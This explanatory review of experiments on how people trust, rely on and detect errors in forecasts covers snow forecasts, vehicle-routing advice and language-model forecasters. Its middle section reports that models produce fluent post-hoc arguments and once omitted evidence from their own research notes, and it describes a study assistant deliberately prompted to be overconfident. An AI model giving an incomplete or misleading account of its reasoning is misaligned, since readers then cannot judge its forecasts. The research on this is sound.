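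In Experiment 2 the display matched the outcome, so three cues pointed to heavy snow. Under the rule, that meant six to eight inches, and the school should close. The forecast and the data supported opposite decisions, so a student who knew the rule would have seen that the forecast was wrong.

Students who didn't know the rule could have learned some of it from earlier trials. On the first trial, two cues pointed to heavy snow, the forecast was five inches, and five inches fell. On the fifth, three cues did, the forecast was seven inches, and seven inches fell. A very careful student might have noticed that the sixth display looked like the fifth and wondered why the forecast was two inches lower. But the student would have had to remember a display that was no longer on the screen, and the only clue was that one more cue pointed to heavy snow than on the first trial.

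Most people would read such a display imperfectly, and the usefulness of an imperfect reading depends on the tool's reliability. Suppose a student senses a conflict between the data and the forecast for 60% of bad forecasts and 20% of good ones, and that accepting a bad forecast is as harmful as rejecting a good one. Out of 100 forecasts from the 70% reliable tool, the student will suspect 18 bad forecasts and 14 good ones. A suspected forecast is then more likely to be bad than good, so the student should reject it. With the 90% reliable tool, the student will suspect only 6 bad forecasts and 18 good ones, and should follow even the suspected forecasts. In Experiment 1, suspicion could not help with either tool because the display did not depend on whether the forecast was right.

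### What happened to trust, reliance and accuracy

The table shows how showing the raw data changed each measure. Short's statistical models allowed the effect to differ between the two levels of reliability, so these figures appear to describe the 70% reliable forecaster. Changes in reliance and accuracy are in log-odds, where zero means no change.

| Effect of showing the data | Experiment 1 (202 students) | Experiment 2 (161 students) |
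|---|---|---|
| Trust before the outcome | +0.39 | +0.62 |
| Trust after the outcome | +0.33 | +0.52 |
| Trust at the end of the block | −0.09 (not significant) | +0.45 |
| Reliance | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.53 |
| Accuracy of decisions | −0.34 | +0.11 (not significant) |

In Experiment 1, the data raised trust on each trial even though they could not reveal an error. Students followed the forecasts about as often with the data as without them, but their decisions were less accurate. If they were right about 70% of the time without the data, which fits Short's results, the coefficient implies that they were right about 62% of the time with the data. Since they followed about the same number of forecasts overall, they would have accepted about four more bad forecasts and rejected about four more good ones in every 100 trials.

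In Experiment 2 the data raised trust further but made students follow the 70% reliable forecaster less often, by roughly eight or nine percentage points. Their decisions did not become significantly more accurate. Short suggests that they trusted the cues more and the prediction less. The trust question was about the forecast, but the data were on the same screen and some students may have rated the whole display, so a higher rating does not show that they found the predicted number more believable.

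The thesis found that trust rose but detection of inaccurate forecasts did not improve, at least as measured by the accuracy of decisions. It did not find that raw data increased acceptance. Reliance stayed the same in one experiment and fell in the other, whereas pooled experiments had found that transparency usually raises reliance.

At the end, 78% of students in Experiment 1 and 84% in Experiment 2 preferred the forecasts that came with data. 55% and 63% thought these forecasts were more accurate, although the forecasters with and without data were equally reliable. (For Experiment 2, the thesis's table gives different counts from its text, but the table's counts are identical to those for another question and look like a copying error.) The belief was mistaken in Experiment 1 but had some basis in Experiment 2, because there the forecast and the data together contained more information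 about the snow than the forecast alone.

Students also estimated fairly well how often the forecasters erred. Those with the 70% reliable forecasters estimated an error rate of about 32% on average, close to the true 30%. Those with the 90% reliable forecasters estimated 16% in Experiment 1 and 18% in Experiment 2, above the true 10%. Yet students followed the 70% reliable forecasters on about 82–85% of trials. Short considers this too much, but, as the arithmetic of matching showed, it can be sensible to follow a tool more often than it is right.

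### Why the accuracy results are hard to interpret

The students saw different forecasts with the data than without them, and this difference alone could have changed the students' accuracy. They generally followed forecasts more readily the further these were from six inches, and were especially reluctant to follow a forecast of exactly six inches, where slightly less snow would reverse the decision. Distance from six inches explained 31% of the variation in reliance in Experiment 1 and 42% in Experiment 2, while reliability and raw data together explained 4% and 9%.

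This caution was partly justified. The 70% reliable forecasters were wrong on three of every seven forecasts between four and seven inches, and never wrong outside that range. But doubting a six-inch forecast was more justified in the block without data. Across both levels of reliability, two of the three six-inch forecasts in that block were wrong, compared with one of the four in the block with data.

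A student could ignore the icons, follow half of the six-inch forecasts and follow all the others. With the 70% reliable forecasters, this student would be right 75% of the time without data and 70% with data. With the 90% reliable forecasters, the figures would be 90% and 80%. The data would seem to reduce accuracy by five or ten percentage points even though the student had ignored them. The fall in Experiment 1 is therefore weak evidence that useless data harm decisions.

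The same forecasts and outcomes appeared in Experiment 2, where accuracy did not fall. Comparing the effect of the data across the two experiments avoids much of the problem, because each set of forecasts was the same in both. The data's effect on accuracy was 0.45 log-odds better in Experiment 2, about three times the standard error calculated from the published test statistics. This suggests that students made better use of data that could reveal errors than of data that could not. Short found no significant difference in accuracy between the experiments (p = .07), but that test seems to have compared overall accuracy, including the blocks without data. The students were not randomly assigned to the experiments, so the comparison is only a hint that some of them detected errors.

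Experiment 2 also gave students few chances to detect errors. In the blocks with data, they saw three bad forecasts from the 70% reliable forecaster and one from the 90% reliable forecaster. Every student saw the same bad forecasts, so the result for the 90% reliable forecaster depends on responses to a single bad forecast, regardless of how many students took part.

Even a perfect reader of the cues might not have caught all four errors. The ranges in the rule overlap, and the data certainly supported the opposite decision only on the sixth trial, described above. On another trial, the forecast was seven inches and five fell. The display had two cues for heavy snow, which meant four to six inches, so a reader could tell that seven was too high but not whether the school should stay open. On the other two trials, the forecast was six inches and four fell, or the reverse. Two cues could represent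 either amount, so the display may not have conflicted with the forecast. Several students also said they found the data confusing. The lack of a clear improvement is therefore weak evidence about what people would do with data they understood.

The students had little reason to try hard, either. Short adapted the task from Burgeno and Joslyn's *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, in which participants started with 120 points. They lost two points for closing a school and six for leaving one open in heavy snow, and earned a dollar for every four points they kept above 72. With these penalties, closing is worthwhile whenever the chance of heavy snow is above one in three. Short describes no points or cash. A student who thought leaving a school open in a storm was much worse than closing it needlessly might sensibly have closed it on a forecast of five inches, but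 the analysis would have counted this as a failure to rely on the forecaster.

Short also excluded people who were right on half of the trials or fewer, seven in Experiment 1 and two in Experiment 2. Some may have done badly because the data misled them, but they were too few to have changed the results much. The participants were students averaging about 20 years old, not officials who make such decisions. Short completed the thesis under two advisers at Colorado State University, and no journal or conference appears to have reviewed it.

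### Errors that people had learned to check

Two peer-reviewed experiments gave people better opportunities to find a program's mistakes. In both, participants chose between two uninhabited vehicles for a mission, with advice from a program. The program sometimes left out a relevant factor, such as rain on a vehicle's route, or miscalculated its effect. Participants could find the correct values on a map and in a list of alerts. A more detailed display also showed which factors the program had counted and how much each had added or subtracted. As in Short's Experiment 2, comparing the two sources could reveal an error, but these participants had learned to do the whole calculation themselves and had practised it 20 times.

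In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave each participant 100 trials with the detailed display and 100 with a simpler one. The advice was right 75% of the time. The results below are for the 64 participants who saw no information about the program's confidence.

| | Simpler display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
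| Wrong advice accepted | 28% | 27% |
| d' | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Response bias c | −0.23 | −0.40 |

Participants became better at telling right advice from wrong, but nearly all of the improvement came from making fewer incredulity errors. They made almost as many gullibility errors as before. If their acceptance threshold had stayed the same, the higher d' should have reduced their acceptance of wrong advice by about six percentage points. But the change in c shows that they also became more willing to accept advice, which cancelled almost all of that reduction.

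Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Their experiment, which Short cites, had 193 participants and compared programs that were 65% and 90% reliable. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the program's information was accurate. The detailed display raised the share of correct advice that they accepted for the right reasons from 88% to 94%. It did not significantly change how often they rejected wrong advice. With the 90% reliable program, they rejected 65% of it with the detailed display and 67% with the simpler one.

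Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examine a detailed display less closely when the program is usually right. Participants also reached correct decisions faster with more detail, in 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18. They may have checked less, or checking may have been easier because the display did some of the arithmetic for them. Gegoff and colleagues note that they can't tell from their data whether people failed to look at the details or looked and misunderstood them, and propose tracking eye movements to find out.

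## Forecasts that come with a written argument

A language model can give the school official a 20% chance of six inches of snow and three paragraphs explaining why. Unlike the apartment formula, this explanation changes with every forecast, so it could reveal what is wrong with tonight's. But it comes from the same model as the forecast, unlike the raw weather data, and the model also selects the evidence the official sees. The explanation will read just as smoothly if the model leaves out a fall in air pressure.

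A written argument can help people spot a bad forecast. Suppose the model forecasts a 20% chance of heavy snow, with the argument that the storm will stay offshore, and the official has just seen a map that shows it heading inland. The official now has a good reason to reject the forecast, which the number alone would not have provided. But arguments help in this way only if bad forecasts tend to come with worse arguments and readers notice the difference.

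### How the argument and the number can come apart

A model can write its argument after its answer is fixed. In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues took the answer to which a model assigned the highest probability on a multiple-choice question, then prompted the model again to explain it. They conjecture that once the answer is fixed, the model produces whatever text fits it best, which makes the explanation sound too certain.

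In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer to a question was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a plausible paragraph for each. The researchers had supplied both answers, so neither paragraph could describe how the model had reached one.

The written argument for a forecast can omit something important that the forecasting program found in its research. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) examined full records of the research behind such forecasts. They work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters. One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a new national strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, gave this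 a 72% chance, but no such strike took place. Its argument relied on the union president's warning that the next phase would be "total". At the same press conference, he had said that the union would meet first to decide when to begin. The model's research notes mentioned this meeting but its final argument did not, so someone who read only the argument would not have learned that the union had yet to make that decision.

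The argument doesn't determine the number either. The case for a strike listed points on both sides and gave a probability of 72%, but the same points would have supported 60% or 80% about as well. Liptay and colleagues also ran Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 38% of them, some runs put the chance above 50% and others below. A user normally sees only one run and has no sign that another might have argued the opposite. FutureSearch also describes rarer cases in which the model's probability contradicted its own analysis. Readers can catch these more easily because they see both the probability and the analysis.

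### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested how such explanations affect how well people notice wrong answers. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented AI called "Theta" gave each participant four correct answers and four wrong ones. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. In the table, an answer counts as accepted if the participant submitted the same one. The table also adds d' and c, calculated from the average rates.

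| Theta's answer came with | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | Response bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation only | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources only | 73% | 68% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d' result from the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues used only questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already thought. The changes between rows are more informative than the values themselves.

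Explanations mainly lowered people's threshold for accepting an answer, so they accepted more correct answers and more wrong ones. The small rise in d' could easily be due to chance. Sources raised d' by about half a point, because people accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. When Theta gave explanations without sources, participants rated its justifications about equally good for correct answers (5.52 out of 7) and wrong ones (5.51).

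Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Those who did click found real pages that were mostly accurate, so a wrong answer often came with links that contradicted it. The benefit would presumably be smaller if a model invented its sources or cited only pages that agreed with it. It may also be smaller for forecasts. Readers can look up the population of Brazil on a web page, but when the question is whether a strike will happen next month, they can only check whether the argument describes the evidence accurately.

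Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves by including evidence that the answer was wrong. The one about Brazil answered "yes", then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil at just under half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. This suggests that contradictions in an explanation can help people notice a wrong answer, though the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

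In a study of explanation length, Steyvers and colleagues had 301 participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. With ordinary explanations, the participants' estimates distinguished correct answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities for their answers had areas of 0.75 to 0.78. In the standard signal detection model, these figures correspond to a d' of about 0.3 for the people and about 1 for the models. The models' probabilities therefore contained much information about likely errors that their explanations did not convey.

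The researchers then varied the length. Long explanations typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, short ones had 24 to 34, and the shortest answers had about nine words and no reasons. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at recognising errors. Their score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure" probably lowered both scores, because the researchers had added them without regard to whether the answer was right. The effect of length on confidence fits the idea that people treat an explanation's appearance as a sign of competence, one of the four mechanisms that could explain the apartment results.

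When Steyvers and colleagues picked out the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's own probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted. A forecaster in the same position can at least move their estimate towards the usual frequency of such events.

Readers may be more tempted to judge an argument by its style when they have more work to do. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, participants relied more on surface features and accepted well-written errors as credible. The evaluation method also changed with each round, so task density may not be the only cause.

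### A good assistant and a deliberately poor one

These experiments used factual questions, but *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested real forecasts. In November 2023, 991 people predicted six quantities for the end of the following month, such as the number of commercial flights worldwide and the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. They could discuss the questions with an AI assistant. One group's assistant had instructions to follow the practices of unusually accurate human forecasters, and another's had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). Both assistants used GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best models available. A control group had a much weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

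The scores below are average errors, so lower is better. Schoenegger and colleagues limited extreme values and divided each error by the spread of the control group's errors on the same question.

| | Control | Well-prompted assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
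| Migrants arriving in Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Roubles to the dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Across all six questions, both assistants reduced errors by about a quarter compared with the control group, and they did not differ significantly from each other. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected this result. Many people seem to have misunderstood it, and the overconfident assistant's users did better partly because they gave much higher numbers. Without that question, the well-prompted assistant was significantly better. Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs confirmation.

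The overconfident assistant's users could have beaten the control group while believing everything it told them, so their success doesn't show that they noticed its poor advice and corrected it. When the researchers asked each assistant directly for a forecast, the overconfident one was further from the truth on all six questions. Its direct forecast for flights was 46% too high, yet its users had almost no error on the scale in the table. People could type any number, and some guesses in the control group were probably wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a forecast that is 46% too high is very good on that scale.

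The migrants question is a better test for gullibility errors because the overconfident assistant's direct forecast was nearly six times the true number. Its users were barely more accurate than the control group, and their error was twice that of the other assistant's users. On the rouble question, where its forecast was 70% too high, they were slightly less accurate than the control group. These results suggest that advice did some harm when it was inaccurate enough, but they don't show how many people believed it. Participants chose what to ask, so some may never have received a number, and the average errors don't show how much weight people gave to good forecasts and how much to bad ones. The study also had no group without an assistant, so it can't show whether either assistant was better than none.

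### How accurate AI forecasters are in 2026

The experiment with GPT-4 Turbo is a poor guide to what AI can do now. Schoenegger and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 forecast significantly worse than the median of a human crowd and not significantly better than random guessing. By 2026, the best AI forecasters were competing with the best people. FutureSearch published standings for the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, in which bots and people answer the same questions. A bot called laertes was ahead of every human, and FutureSearch's own bot was ahead of the third-placed human. In a contest on financial markets that summer, at least one person scored higher than FutureSearch's bot.

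Benchmarks usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Liptay and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 on 1,417 questions about late 2025, with access only to web pages saved before the outcomes were known, and it scored 0.131. About 27% of the events happened, so someone who always said 27% would have scored about 0.20. On a newer set of questions, which FutureSearch used between June and August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.116 on yes-or-no questions and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at a low effort setting, scored 0.137. The two sets contain different questions, so comparing scores between them doesn't show how much the models improved.

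FutureSearch sells forecasting and runs this benchmark, and its own system tops the table. The training data for Opus 5 extend to May 2026, around when FutureSearch wrote the last questions. The company found no sign that the model had been trained on any outcomes, but says its more recent training data may have helped it.

Leading models are now accurate enough that most people would do better on questions like these by accepting a model's forecast, so rejecting forecasts indiscriminately reduces their accuracy more than it did in 2023. The models' errors are rarer, but the arguments that accompany them are no less fluent. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people can pick out the bad forecasts of a model this accurate, with and without its written argument.

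### A 3% chance of talks that took place

Opus 4.6 gave a 3% chance that Israel and Lebanon would publicly announce the start of direct negotiations by the end of 2025. FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word* explains that Lebanon's parliamentary speaker, Nabih Berri, had just said that an American initiative for talks had "collapsed" after Israel rejected it, and that the model treated his statement as final. Military officers from the two countries were already meeting under the auspices of UN peacekeepers. Civilians joined these meetings on 3 December, which FutureSearch counts as the start of direct negotiations.

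The model's argument cited evidence against its own forecast, an article headlined "Witkoff Pushes Lebanon Towards Direct Talks with Israel" (Steve Witkoff was an American envoy). According to FutureSearch, the article described the format that the talks later took. Even a reader who looked only at the list of sources could have asked why a forecast that talks had almost no chance of happening was based partly on a report that the United States was pressing for them.

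The reader could also have checked what had collapsed. Naharnet's *Berri*, a Lebanese news site's report of Berri's remarks, describes a specific American proposal under which Israel would stop its attacks for two months and the process would end with an Israeli withdrawal and talks on borders and security. Berri's statement showed that this plan had failed, but a much smaller step could still satisfy the question. In the same interview, with the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Berri said that the committee overseeing the ceasefire was the only remaining diplomatic path and that it would now meet every two weeks instead of sporadically.

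These checks are easier to think of now that we know what happened. In October, the headline about Witkoff was also consistent with another failed American effort, and Israel had just said no. A reader who made all the checks would have had good reason to think 3% was too low, but little reason to predict that talks would begin. If the checks had raised the estimate to 15%, the squared error would have fallen only from 0.94 to 0.72.

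The wording of the question matters too. Axios' *Netanyahu announces negotiations with Lebanon after U.S. pressure* (April 2026) reported that Israel's prime minister had announced negotiations after his government had refused a proposal for direct peace talks. Someone who took "direct negotiations" to mean peace talks between the governments might therefore say that they had not begun in December. The reader needed to know what would count as direct negotiations before judging whether 3% was reasonable.

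Even if the talks clearly counted, one outcome cannot refute a 3% forecast. Suppose a reader was 90% sure that 3% was right and thought that otherwise the chance was 30%. After the talks began, the reader should have been about 47% sure that 3% had been right. That is a large drop, but it doesn't settle whether the forecast was right. This calculation also assumes that the reader chose the question in advance, whereas FutureSearch chose it because the forecast had failed. If a perfect forecaster gave 3% to 200 different events, about six would happen, and someone could select those six afterwards as apparent failures.

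Liptay and colleagues tried to limit the effect of hindsight. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of Opus 4.6's forecasts, including its least accurate and those that did worst compared with a stronger AI forecaster. The stronger forecaster had not known the outcomes either, so a better forecast had been possible in those cases. This isn't a complete safeguard, since a forecaster can also come closer to the truth by luck. The experts found significant errors of reasoning in only 24 of the 130, even though the forecasts had been chosen for being badly wrong.

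### The model's gullibility and the reader's

FutureSearch calls the model gullible because it took Berri at his word. This criticism concerns how the model interpreted a politician, not whether anyone believed the model. A reader makes a gullibility error by accepting the 3% forecast when the available evidence shows that it is too low. Accepting it would have been an error even if the talks had never begun.

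A reader can easily make the same mistake as the model. Someone who also takes "collapsed" to mean that all contact is over will find the model's argument sound, because it contains the inference they would have made themselves. The written argument is therefore least useful to the readers who most need it. A reader who knows how politicians bargain may spot the weak step immediately, and so benefits from having the argument as well as the number.

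General distrust of the model does not help much either. Taking a union leader literally made the strike forecast too high, and taking a speaker literally made the Lebanese forecast too low, so no fixed adjustment corrects both. Since nearly three quarters of the events in this set of questions did not happen, a reader who dismissed every low forecast would also have rejected many good ones.

FutureSearch thinks most people would have been less credulous than the model in a similar case. In October 2025, President Trump cut off diplomatic contact with Venezuela. Opus 4.6 put the chance of confirmed direct contact by the end of the year at 10%, but Trump telephoned President Maduro in November. People may well have doubted that Trump would keep to his decision, but FutureSearch reports no test of this, and doubting Trump is different from doubting a well-written forecast that quotes him.

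## Design choices that help users detect bad forecasts

Users who distrust every forecast equally will reject good ones along with bad ones. To tell them apart, users need a sign that a particular forecast may be wrong, knowledge of where the tool tends to fail, or a reason to look for evidence elsewhere. Designers have tried to supply all three, and the results depend largely on whether users end up with diagnostic information, which differs between good and bad forecasts.

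### A demand forecast shown in two ways

A shop manager orders lemonade a week ahead, and a program forecasts that the shop will sell 500 bottles next week. The first version of the screen shows this number and a description of the model, which was trained on three years of sales and uses price, season and temperature. The description may help the manager decide whether to use the program at all, but it is the same every week, so it gives no reason to doubt this week's forecast more than last week's.

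On the second version, three other items replace the description.

| What the manager sees | When it is diagnostic |
|---|---|
| A range of 420 to 580 bottles, which should contain actual sales in eight weeks out of ten | If the range is wider in weeks when the forecast tends to miss by more |
| An average error of 50 bottles in 12 similar weeks | If the program forecasts weeks like these better or worse than other weeks |
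| A notice that a two-for-one offer starts on Monday and that the model's data include no promotions | If forecasts for promotion weeks are worse than others, which is very likely |

The notice is the most useful item because it also suggests which way the forecast is wrong. The range would be a warning if the program usually gave a narrower one, such as 470 to 530, but it wouldn't help users judge this week's forecast if the program always added and subtracted 80.

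The notice also undermines the range and the past error, because both come from weeks without promotions. A manager who reads "420 to 580" and orders 600 bottles to be safe has trusted a range that does not apply. A better screen would hide both figures whenever the notice appeared. The manager would still know only that 500 is probably too low, and would need other evidence, such as cola sales during a similar offer, to decide how many bottles to order.

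Suppose the shop forecasts sales of 100 products, and 20 of the forecasts are bad. Ten products are on special offer, and their forecasts carry a notice. Eight of these ten forecasts are bad, as are 12 of the other 90. A manager who used to accept every forecast now questions the ten with a notice. This prevents eight of the 20 gullibility errors and risks at most two incredulity errors. Ten forecasts picked at random would include only two bad ones on average. A manager who assumes that every forecast without a notice is good will still accept the other 12 bad forecasts.

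The apartment experiments tested a similar notice, the red message about an odd combination of rooms. The message appeared only above unusual apartments, so the experiments could not show how often people would reject good forecasts if such notices were common.

### Probabilities and ranges

Ordinary forecast errors can make people ignore the next warning. In an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), people decided whether to salt roads after seeing forecasts of the overnight temperature. Burgeno (2019), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency On User Trust*, reports that participants trusted the forecasts more, and were more likely to take precautions, when the errors were small than when they were large. Giving a probability might reduce this reaction, because someone who has read "80% chance of ice" expects some nights without ice.

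*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared probabilities with plain recommendations. In the first study, 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could either pay a fixed cost (25 tokens for half of the students, 75 for the rest) or risk losing 100 tokens. Everyone knew the loss would occur in about half of the rounds. Some students also saw the exact probability for each round, some saw a recommendation calculated from it, some saw both, and some saw neither.

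Under the cost rule, a student who could avoid the risk for 75 tokens should pay only if the chance of a loss is above 75%. Without a forecast, this student should take the risk every time, so a forecast is useful mainly when it gives the student a reason to depart from that routine. Bolton and Katok found that showing probabilities worked better for getting people to depart from their routine when they should, while showing recommendations worked better for keeping them to it when it was right. Showing both gave most of the benefit of each.

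Bolton and Katok attribute the weakness of recommendations to their false certainty. If the chance of a loss is 80%, the advice to pay will be unnecessary one time in five. People who see only the advice treat this as a false alarm and become less likely to follow the next recommendation, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. In a second study, they explained in more detail how they had calculated the recommendations, but found little evidence that this could replace giving the probabilities.

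Probabilities made people less likely to disregard a sound warning after a false alarm, which is an incredulity error. The game could not test how probabilities affect gullibility errors, because the stated probabilities were always right, since a computer used them to draw each outcome.

The first experiment in Burgeno's thesis used the school-closure task that Short later adapted, with 363 students in the analysis. Half saw only a snowfall forecast, and the other half also saw a chance of at least six inches of snow, which ranged from 30% to 60% on the main trials. But at least six inches fell on half of the trials at every stated probability, so a higher probability did not mean that this much snow was more likely. Adding the probabilities made no significant difference to the results, and Burgeno suggests that their unreliability may be the reason.

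Someone who believed these probabilities could easily have done worse than someone who ignored them. The task's penalties were two points for closing the school and six for keeping it open in heavy snow. A student who believed a 30% forecast would have kept the school open, because the expected penalty was only 1.8 points. The true chance was 50%, so the expected penalty was actually three points. A precise probability gives users one more number they might wrongly believe, and they need to see many cases to discover that it is wrong.

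### Reliability indicators for single forecasts

A reliability indicator is a score, icon or colour that shows how much the user should rely on a particular output. It can reduce both errors if low scores tend to accompany bad forecasts. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* (Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter that tested this fairly directly. Pilots used a system that helped them deal with ice on the aircraft. Those who saw an updated confidence value for each encounter made more accurate decisions than those who saw only the system's overall reliability.

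Reliability indicators don't always help users. Fröhlich and colleagues also cite a study by Rukzio and colleagues of a program that filled in forms on mobile phones. People whose version showed reliability indicators took slightly longer and made more errors than people with the standard version.

Fröhlich and colleagues' own study involved only ten experts in digital construction management, who used a dashboard with optimistic, moderate and pessimistic scenarios to estimate the cost of renovating a seven-storey building. Each expert used the dashboard with and without reliability indicators, which reflected who had supplied the figures, how recent they were and whether the supplier faced a contractual penalty.

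| | Without indicators | With indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Could not give an estimate | 6 experts | 2 experts |
| Always chose the moderate scenario | 4 experts | 4 experts |
| Matched the scenario to the reliability shown | – | 4 experts |
| Average confidence in the estimate (1 to 5) | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Rating of the system's reliability and competence (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 3.6 |

Four experts clearly paid attention to the indicators. With the indicators, the experts also tended to be more confident when the data were more reliable, although with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. The research questions concerned how the experts made their estimates and what they thought of the dashboard, not whether the estimates were right, so the study cannot show an effect on either error. The last row of the table is somewhat concerning because the experts thought the dashboard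 more competent when it had indicators, even though a third of those trials used low-reliability data. An indicator may raise people's opinion of a system as a whole while warning them about some of its outputs.

### Knowledge of where a tool fails

A track record is more useful for spotting bad forecasts if the designer breaks it down by type of case. Suppose 90 of the lemonade program's last 100 forecasts were good. Those might include 78 good forecasts in 80 ordinary weeks and 12 in 20 very hot weeks. A manager who sees the two records separately has much more reason to check a forecast for a hot week, and less reason to distrust the program's forecasts for ordinary weeks after it misjudges a heatwave. The breakdown could therefore reduce gullibility errors in hot weeks and incredulity errors in ordinary weeks.

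Each category needs enough cases, however. A program that is wrong once in ten forecasts has a 41% chance of making at least one mistake in any five. A screen with many small categories will therefore show some apparent weaknesses that are only bad luck, and a manager who takes them seriously will reject good forecasts.

Designers can also disclose a tool's limits without providing any record, as the notice about promotions does. But users must then work out what the limit implies for the case at hand, and they may know that a forecast is wrong without knowing what to replace it with.

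*Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) compared learning about an algorithm's limit from an explanation with learning about it from experience. In the main experiment, 1,263 people estimated the number of dots in each of 16 images, which had between about 900 and 3,100 dots each. They made a guess, saw an algorithm's estimate and then gave a final guess. The algorithm counted the dots in three small squares and scaled the result up to the whole image. It always placed the squares near the edges, where these images had fewer dots, so its estimates were much too low.

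One group of participants saw the squares and read how the algorithm used them, which gave them enough information to work out that it would underestimate. A second group learned the true number after each round. A third group received both kinds of information, and a fourth received neither. The table shows the average distance of participants' final guesses from the algorithm's estimate and from the truth, measured as a difference in natural logarithms. A distance of 0.69 means one number is about twice the other.

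| Information | Distance from the algorithm | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Explanation | 0.84 | 1.26 |
| True answer after each round | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The explanation moved people's guesses away from the biased estimates, but also further from the truth. Part of this loss of accuracy came from very low guesses, including many zeros, which were more common among people who had seen the explanation. When Biermann and colleagues excluded guesses below 100, the loss was much smaller and only just statistically significant. They conclude only that the explanation did not improve accuracy. They suggest that people recognised the bias but had no better number to use.

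The algorithm's estimates were bad, but in the group without any information, they were closer to the truth than the average first guess in 14 of the 16 rounds. The explanation may therefore have stopped people from believing a biased algorithm but also led them to discard advice that would still have helped them. They could have treated its estimate as a minimum and guessed higher, but Biermann and colleagues saw no sign that they did.

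Experience worked much better: people who learned the true answers were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6, compared with about 2.5 for people without information. But they may have improved without learning much about the algorithm, because someone who has just seen that an image contained 2,000 dots can start from that number when guessing the next one. In this group, the average first guess was more accurate than the algorithm's estimate in 14 of the 16 rounds, so moving away from that estimate was usually right. Biermann and colleagues acknowledge that separating these effects would require another group that saw the true answers but no algorithm.

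In another treatment, 302 people received both the explanation and the true answers, and the dots were evenly spread in every second image, so the edges were representative of the whole and the algorithm's estimates were accurate. People's final guesses were closer to the algorithm's estimates when these were accurate, which Biermann and colleagues interpret as evidence that people can adjust their reliance to the circumstances. This measure cannot establish that, because people who ignored the algorithm but had become good at guessing would also end up close to its accurate estimates and far from its inaccurate ones. The weight of advice, which accounts for the first guess, would be a better test.

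### Warnings and instructions to be sceptical

A general warning is the easiest intervention to add, because the designer does not need to know which outputs are wrong. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested one in personnel selection. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated them. The researchers had planted three errors in the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it had missed an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' pages.

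One group read a basic description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems sometimes made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. A third group read that the law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to justify it.

The warning about errors led to more checking. For the first job, the warned group opened about 15 pages of detailed information on average, compared with eight in the group with only the basic description. For the second job, the warned group spent twice as long reading applicants' interviews with a chatbot. But they did not choose significantly better. On average, they picked 4.39 of the five best applicants for each job, while the other group picked 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. The warned group still rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7. Telling people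 they were responsible had no significant effect on their checking or their choices.

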